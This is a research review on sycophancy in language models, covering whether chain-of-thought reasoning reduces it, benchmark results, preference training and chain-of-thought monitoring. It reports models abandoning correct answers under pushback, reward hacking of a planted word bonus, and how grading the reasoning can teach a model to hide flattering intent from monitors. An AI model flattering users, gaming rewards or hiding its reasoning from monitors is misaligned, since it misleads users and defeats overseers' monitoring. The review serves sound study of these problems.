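| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

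Reasoning helped five of the six models, and it helped Qwen2.5-7B a great deal. The sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed the user's suggestion about twice as often when it reasoned. Most of these models are old, and only o3-mini is a reasoning model. It reasons before it replies even when the prompt asks for the answer alone, so its two conditions differ less than the other models'.

All six models were more sycophantic on questions with no single right answer, such as moral dilemmas and feedback on someone's writing. Reasoning usually reduced sycophancy on these questions too, but the evidence is strongest for questions with a checkable answer, where people seldom ask for flattery.

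### Good reasoning, wrong answer

When Qwen3-32B gave in to pushback, its chain of thought often still supported its original answer. For example, when asked where tonsillar tissue is found, the model correctly chose C. After a single "Are you sure?", it worked through the options again, concluded that C was right, and then told the user that the answer was D.

Li and colleagues had a language model read each chain of thought and report which answer the chain reached. With reasoning on, the chain still supported the correct answer in 50.7 per cent of the cases where the tested model first gave in on a general-knowledge question. With reasoning off, the text before the answer supported the correct answer in only 12.8 per cent of such cases. They conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what a model works out and what it tells the user.

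Most of that difference has a happier explanation. Multiplying these shares by the rates of giving in shows what happened per 100 correct answers:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Gave in, though the text still supported the right answer | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Gave in, and the text no longer did | 26.2 | 5.9 |

Reasoning removed more than three quarters of the cases in the second row, so the first row makes up a much larger share of the remaining cases. The first row grew by only about two cases in 100.

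Li and colleagues tried to fix answers to the general-knowledge questions by rewriting them to match the chain of thought. This damaged 56 per cent of the answers it changed or checked and corrected 13 per cent. When the user pushes for a wrong option, the chain of thought contains both that option and the right one, and the rewritten answer often contained the wrong one.

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy was about as common in models' chains of thought as in their answers. They gave five reasoning models questions about images, such as clock faces, geometry problems and pathology slides, and had the user assert a wrong answer. On the geometry and other mathematics problems, they then replaced the chain of thought with the one the model had written before the user's assertion, which restored the correct answer in 79.2 per cent of the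 cases where the model had given in to the user.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Li's judge recorded only which option the chain of thought reached. Islam's judges also counted a chain as sycophantic if it treated the user's claim as a reason to rework the problem, even when the final answer stayed the same. The studies also used different models and tasks.

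Bad reasoning can be hard to spot. Feng and colleagues found calculation errors, invented facts and contradictions in chains of thought that ended in agreement with the user. On matters of opinion, they also found one-sided arguments. Yet a suggestion from the user hardly changed the length, vocabulary or sentence structure of the reasoning, so a reader would have to check the argument itself to find these flaws.

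### Training the reasoning on preferences

These experiments tested finished models, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues tested the training itself by training models to reason before answering everyday requests. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Model-rewarded Thinking (RLMT), uses a preference reward model to score the response but not the chain of thought before it. The main experiments used GRPO to train models on about 7,500 requests from real WildChat conversations.

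For each reasoning model, they trained a partner with the same prompts and the same reward model but no chain of thought. Before reinforcement learning, both imitated responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the reasoning removed for the partner. This makes it a much fairer comparison than one between products. The results for the two models that started from chat versions of Llama and Qwen were:

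| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, no reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B, no reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (chat) | 42.0 | 50.4 | 37.4 | 46.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 45.6 | 58.7 | 41.6 | 50.5 |
| ArenaHard 2 (chat) | 19.9 | 22.9 | 16.3 | 20.8 |
| PopQA (facts) | 31.8 | 34.0 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 71.7 | 70.0 | 73.1 | 71.5 |
| MATH-500 | 50.6 | 45.2 | 65.8 | 65.0 |

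Reasoning added between 3 and 13 points on the chat tests. Its effect on tests of facts and knowledge was small and mixed, and it didn't help with mathematics. Both versions of Qwen ended up about nine points below the 74.6 it scored on MATH-500 before any of this training. The imitation stage caused the loss, and reinforcement learning recovered some of it.

It is unclear whether the chat gains reflect better answers or only answers that the judges favour. Language models judged all three chat tests, and the reward model was trained on human preferences, so the training and the tests may favour some of the same qualities. Length can't explain the advantage of reasoning, because both kinds of model lengthened their responses by about 170 words. In a blind human comparison of responses to 50 WildBench prompts, the reasoning version of a Llama model beat the non-reasoning version 62 per cent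 of the time. This supports the automatic judges' results, but with so few prompts, an equally good model could win that often by chance.

Other results suggest that some of the gain comes only from presentation. Reinforcement learning raised the share of responses that praised themselves, with phrases such as "Here is a comprehensive response", by 21.7 percentage points in models with reasoning and 11.4 in models without. The share that ended by trying to prompt another message, such as by offering to explain more, rose by 23.2 points with reasoning and 17.6 without. The models without reasoning relied more on bullet points.

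Replacing the original reward model with a stronger one raised the reasoning Llama model's average on the chat tests from 35.4 to 39.0, but lowered its score on MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge, from 61.7 to 47.7. The MMLU-Redux score of the Llama model without reasoning fell less, from 61.2 to 55.6.

Bhaskar and colleagues also planted a flaw in the reward, adding a bonus to any response that contained the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, the word appeared in 96 per cent of the reasoning model's responses and 19 per cent of the non-reasoning model's. By step 100, both were at about 95 per cent. Reasoning seems to have helped the model find the flaw sooner, though this was only one pair of runs.

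None of these tests measured whether the models agreed with users' mistakes, so they don't show whether preference-trained reasoning is more sycophantic. They do show that mixing rewards can improve accuracy in mathematics. When half the prompts were mathematics problems with a correctness reward, the reasoning Llama model's MATH-500 score rose from 19.4 to 24.0, although its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 52.3 to 39.0 per cent.

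### How sycophantic are current models?

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models released up to September 2026. A language model played a user who sent five messages, reacting to each reply and pressing for a favoured answer. One scenario involves a worried employee who wants help to justify manipulated test data. A judge model then scored the conversation from 1 to 4, and anything above 1 counted as a failure. With an ordinary system prompt, the failure rate on 390 sycophancy scenarios ran from 26.2 per cent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Four of the models also had a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth:

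| Model | Failures, ordinary prompt | Failures, balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |

These rates don't apply to everyday use. The researchers built each scenario twice and, where they could, kept a version that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. This made the test harder in general and probably hardest for that model. About two thirds of the failures were mild. The researchers also wrote the balanced prompt with their own scoring rules in mind. The test didn't vary reasoning, so it can't show how much reasoning contributed to any score.

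Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94 per cent of the failures their judge cited came after the first reply, so a test that stopped there would miss most of them. They also measured coldness, such as ignoring a user's distress. A prompt that asked only for accuracy reduced GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures to 3.1 per cent, but raised its failures on the coldness scenarios from 0.9 to 15.5 per cent. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, coldness failures rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. Rewarding only a low sycophancy score might have a similar effect. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against training on their judge's scores at all, because a model would learn to satisfy the judge.

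Islam and colleagues' image questions give a different ranking of slightly older models. They counted how often a model dropped a correct answer for the user's wrong one, averaged over five ways of putting the claim:

| Model | Error stated with the question | Error raised after the model had answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |
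| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |

Grok did far better when it had already committed to an answer before the user spoke up, while Claude did worse. So how the models rank depends on when the user speaks up, even within one study. Simply stating the wrong answer usually swayed the models more than claiming to be very confident of it.

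Other tests measure different things, so their scores cannot be compared directly. *BrokenMath* (2025) asked models to prove theorems that its developers had quietly made false, and GPT-5, the best model at the time, went along with the false statement 29 per cent of the time. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) records how many turns a model takes to change its position and how often it changes. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model a sycophancy score of 0.040 using the company's own prompts.

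Scoring may not be the only problem, because sycophancy may be more than one behaviour. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed kinds in 948 situations. The resulting text was so similar that a classifier identified the right kind only 57.8 per cent of the time, but the model's internal activity separated the three perfectly from its fourteenth layer onward. If they are different behaviours, a fix for one may not reduce the others.

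### Should graders see the chain of thought?

A developer who uses language models as graders has to decide whether to show them the chain of thought or only the answer. A grader that is shown the chain of thought could penalise a model for planning to flatter the user. For R1, DeepSeek showed the reasoning to the safety grader but only the final summary to the helpfulness grader.

Penalising a model for admitting to flattery in its chain of thought can teach it to hide the intent and keep flattering. Suppose an honest answer scores 0 and a flattering one scores 0.5, but a grader subtracts 1 point if the chain of thought admits to flattery. Flattery then scores −0.5 with an admission and 0.5 without one, so training favours flattery with no admission. If the grader can't see the chain of thought, flattery scores 0.5 either way. The reward still favours flattery, but it gives the model no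 reason to hide it in the chain of thought.

Developers can use a model's chain of thought as evidence about its behavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes monitors, automated systems that read a model's reasoning and flag suspicious cases for blocking or review. It argues that the reasoning may reveal things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Rewarding a chain of thought for how it looks can teach the model to keep those things out of its reasoning too, making the reasoning less informative.

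Hiding the chain of thought from graders doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. Training on answers alone can still distort the reasoning, as it did for the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings. Qwen3-32B's chain of thought about the tonsils was correct but its answer was wrong, so a monitor would have had to compare the two to catch the mistake.

OpenAI intends to keep the chain of thought from its graders, but found that it had accidentally given it to some of them when they scored recent models in reinforcement learning. The company presented evidence that the models' reasoning was still useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. Redwood is an outside AI safety organisation, though its reviewer drew substantially on discussions with OpenAI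 staff.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* measures how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as deception. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI was using didn't seem to make them much harder to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". An efficiency reward pushes developers to avoid this extra computation.
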